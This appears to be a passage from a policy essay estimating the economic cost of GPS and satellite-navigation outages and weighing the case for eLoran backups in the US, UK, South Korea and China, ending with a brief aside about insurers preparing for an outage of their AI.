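In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated, for the US standards agency NIST, that a 30-day GPS outage would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. The loss could be about 50 per cent higher in the planting season, because many farmers steer their machinery by GPS. RTI relied heavily on interviews with industry experts, who had to guess how their sectors would cope with such an outage because none had ever happened.

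The latest British estimate comes from Flytkjær and Sabri, who studied a sudden seven-day loss of all satellite navigation for the UK Space Agency:

| Sector | Yearly benefit of satellite navigation (£ million) | Loss in a seven-day outage (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 5,805 | 3,534 |
| Road | 5,674 | 1,660 |
| Maritime | 568 | 1,500 |
| Surveying | 128 | 527 |
| Agriculture | 524 | 224 |
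| Rail | 20 | 140 |
| Aviation | 188 | 4 |
| Finance | 2 | None |
| All sectors, including others | 13,622 | 7,644 |

One week without satellite navigation would cost Britain more than half of what the technology contributes in a year. The annual benefit is measured against a Britain that never adopted satellite navigation and still had its older methods, while the loss is measured for a Britain that has given up those methods and suddenly needs them. For example, tracking emergency vehicles and staff by satellite brings a benefit of £110 million a year, but losing it for a week would cost £1,969 million. The totals exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they leave out some benefits, including those to ports.

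If satellite navigation failed, aviation would lose very little because aircraft still have other ways to navigate. Most of the maritime loss, £1,309 million, would occur at ports, where the automatic cranes have no alternative to satellite positioning. Two sectors that both use satellites heavily can therefore face very different losses, depending on whether they kept a backup.

The total may be too low. Flytkjær and Sabri took what they heard in more than 20 interviews at face value, and they note that people may be reluctant to admit a weakness. They also assumed that existing backups would work as planned, but the Royal Academy of Engineering had found in 2011 that backups were often absent, poorly maintained or rarely exercised. The estimate includes no loss for finance or mobile networks, although Flytkjær's later study found that backups in both would generally last only two to five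 days. It also puts no price on disruption to energy supply.

A loss this large is also unlikely, because most interference is local. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that spoofing around a busy stretch of motorway near Heathrow would cost only £1.28 million. They estimate that a day of jamming at the port of Dover would cost up to £334 million, but that is the value of all the goods passing through on an average day, and most of them would probably be delayed rather than lost. The figures use economic data from 2019, and dependence on satellites has changed since then.

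### How likely an outage must be

*$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (RNT Foundation, 2017) reports a 2017 London Economics estimate that three eLoran masts would cost about £50 million over 15 years, or about £3.3 million a year. Under the sizing rule for standby capacity, the masts break even if the yearly chance of a seven-day outage equals this annual cost divided by the loss they would prevent in such an outage.

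It isn't clear how much of the loss they would prevent. Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that a suitable mix of technologies could reduce it by almost half, but eLoran alone would do less, and it would help only people with receivers. Suppose that 100,000 users each buy a £500 receiver that lasts ten years. That adds £5 million a year:

| Share of the £7,644 million loss that eLoran prevents | Break-even yearly chance, masts only | Break-even yearly chance, masts and receivers |
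|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 10.9% |

The only solar storm on record strong enough to disable all navigation satellites happened in 1859. One such storm in 167 years suggests a yearly chance of about 0.6 per cent, though a single event is weak evidence. At that rate, eLoran would cover its costs, including receivers, if it prevented about 18 per cent of the loss. A storm that severe might also cut off electricity, so the masts would need generators and receiver users would need power too. Deliberate attacks on satellites raise the chance of an outage by an amount nobody can measure.

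The case for a backup is therefore reasonable, but weaker than a comparison of £3.3 million with £7.6 billion suggests. It depends on how many people could use the backup when satellite navigation fails.

### The United States since 2010

The United States once had a ground-based alternative, Loran-C, the predecessor of eLoran. The Coast Guard, which ran it, began shutting it down in February 2010. The government considered the system obsolete and expected to save $190 million over five years. One day without GPS would cost more than five times that amount, by RTI's later estimate.

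The National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018 required the Secretary of Transportation to provide a backup for GPS timing, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) reports that no administration has asked Congress for the money, and that the funds Congress did provide have paid only for studies and trials. The foundation also understands that every president's budget since then has proposed repealing the law. Shreve's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a June 2026 proposal in the House of Representatives, still described the system as "as-yet unimplemented" and added that 15 GPS satellites were operating well beyond their design life.

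The Department of Transportation has focused on helping users adopt commercial products. In June 2024, it awarded more than $7 million to nine companies to test their technology, according to the Volpe Center's *Executing Rapid Phase of the U.S. DOT Complementary Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (2026). The tests ended in June 2025, and department leaders received the report in March 2026. The department awarded five more contracts, worth about $5 million, in October 2025. The RNT Foundation's *U.S. DOT Awards 5 Complementary PNT Rapid Development Contracts* (2025) argues that all of these technologies are already mature and that the contracts partly make up for the lack of a system the government uses.

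The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the US radio spectrum for non-federal users, opened an inquiry into GPS alternatives in March 2025. A year later, it sent a draft rule to the White House for review (Chemical Facility Security News, *FCC Sends PNT Solutions NPRM to OMB*, 2026). The FCC had not yet released the proposal in October 2026, when more than 100 companies and trade associations complained that it might include parts of a plan by the navigation company NextNav (Neenan, *Dozens of Groups Urge Top Trump Officials to Oppose NextNav Plan*, 2026).

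NextNav wants the FCC to reorganise a radio band so that it can run both a ground-based GPS backup and a 5G broadband business. This could pay for the backup without public money, but other users of the band might bear the cost. *NARUC Telecom Committee Opposes NextNav's 900 MHz Plan, FCC Pole Preemption Authority* (Athey, 2026) reports that a committee of state utility regulators opposes the plan. The committee warned that if utilities lost the band, they might have to change more than 160 million electricity, gas and water meters at a cost of up to $100 billion, or about $625 a meter. This estimate assumes that the meters could not share the band with NextNav. A House funding bill would stop the FCC from authorising the plan.

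NextNav has since gained some support. In November 2026 the International Association of Fire Chiefs dropped its opposition and asked the FCC to continue testing (Keith, 2026, *Fire Chiefs Reverse Opposition to NextNav Proposal, Urge FCC to Continue Review*). A month earlier, a senior Pentagon official had said that a programme to protect military bases at home would include "ground-based GPS". The RNT Foundation could find no further details, and it isn't clear whether civilians could use the system.

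### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain's lighthouse authorities ran a prototype eLoran service for ships until the end of 2015. They closed it after France and Norway decided to switch off their own transmitters, which left too few signals to fix a position. One British mast continued to broadcast the time. In late 2025 the UK government announced £155 million for more resilient navigation and timing, including about £70 million for a new eLoran programme. The eLoran funding alone exceeds the £50 million that London Economics had estimated for 15 years of service. If the masts cost twice as much as estimated, an outage would have to be twice as likely for masts alone to break even.

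South Korea has been developing eLoran in response to North Korean jamming, which forced hundreds of fishing boats back to port in 2016. It has used existing Loran stations and aims to locate ships to within about 20 metres near the port of Incheon. Because jamming has repeatedly disrupted satellite navigation in South Korea, the spending may be easier to justify there than in the United States. China combines its satellites with ground-based sources in what the RNT Foundation calls a coherent and integrated system.

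### Why a cheap backup can go unbuilt

In the United States, no agency is responsible for the whole problem in the way that NESO is responsible for buying restart services for Britain's grid. The military runs GPS, the Department of Transportation must provide a timing backup, the FCC controls the frequencies, and other agencies oversee the industries that an outage would harm. The department's 2024 plan relies on these other agencies to identify what their industries need. Each agency can reasonably expect another to pay for the backup.

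Users pay nothing for satellite signals, so a government can't fund a backup by adding a small charge to their bills. A company that sells a backup must compete with a free service that works almost every day of the year, and with local clocks, whose price generally limits what users will pay. Flytkjær estimates that British users might spend about £201 million a year on resilient timing, many times the yearly cost of three eLoran masts. But that estimate is for a disruption of only two days, which many organisations can handle by buying their own clocks. For e-commerce data centres, which already have inexpensive backup clocks, the estimate is only £17,000 a year.

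Organisations also ignore losses that fall on other people. If satellite navigation failed, lost drivers would delay even people who never use it. Financial firms in Britain can face fines of up to 10 per cent of their global turnover for inaccurate timestamps, but Flytkjær found that no firm had ever been fined for a timing failure. He sees signs of a market failure, in which the incentives to buy resilient timing are too weak to prevent wider damage.

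A government that builds the transmitters still has to persuade people to buy receivers. Manufacturers won't make many until they expect customers, and customers have little reason to buy one until they trust that the signal will last. The American and European closures gave them grounds for doubt. If few people buy receivers, the low number of users becomes an argument for closing the system again. A government could break this cycle by committing to run the signal for decades, buying receivers for its own emergency services, and requiring ports and phone networks to prove they can work without satellites.

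A shared reserve of claims handlers would have a similar problem. The handlers could help an insurer only if it had already prepared policy records that outsiders could read, temporary logins, and a way to approve payments without its AI. Each insurer would have to pay for this preparation itself, and would be tempted to put it off until the first outage.
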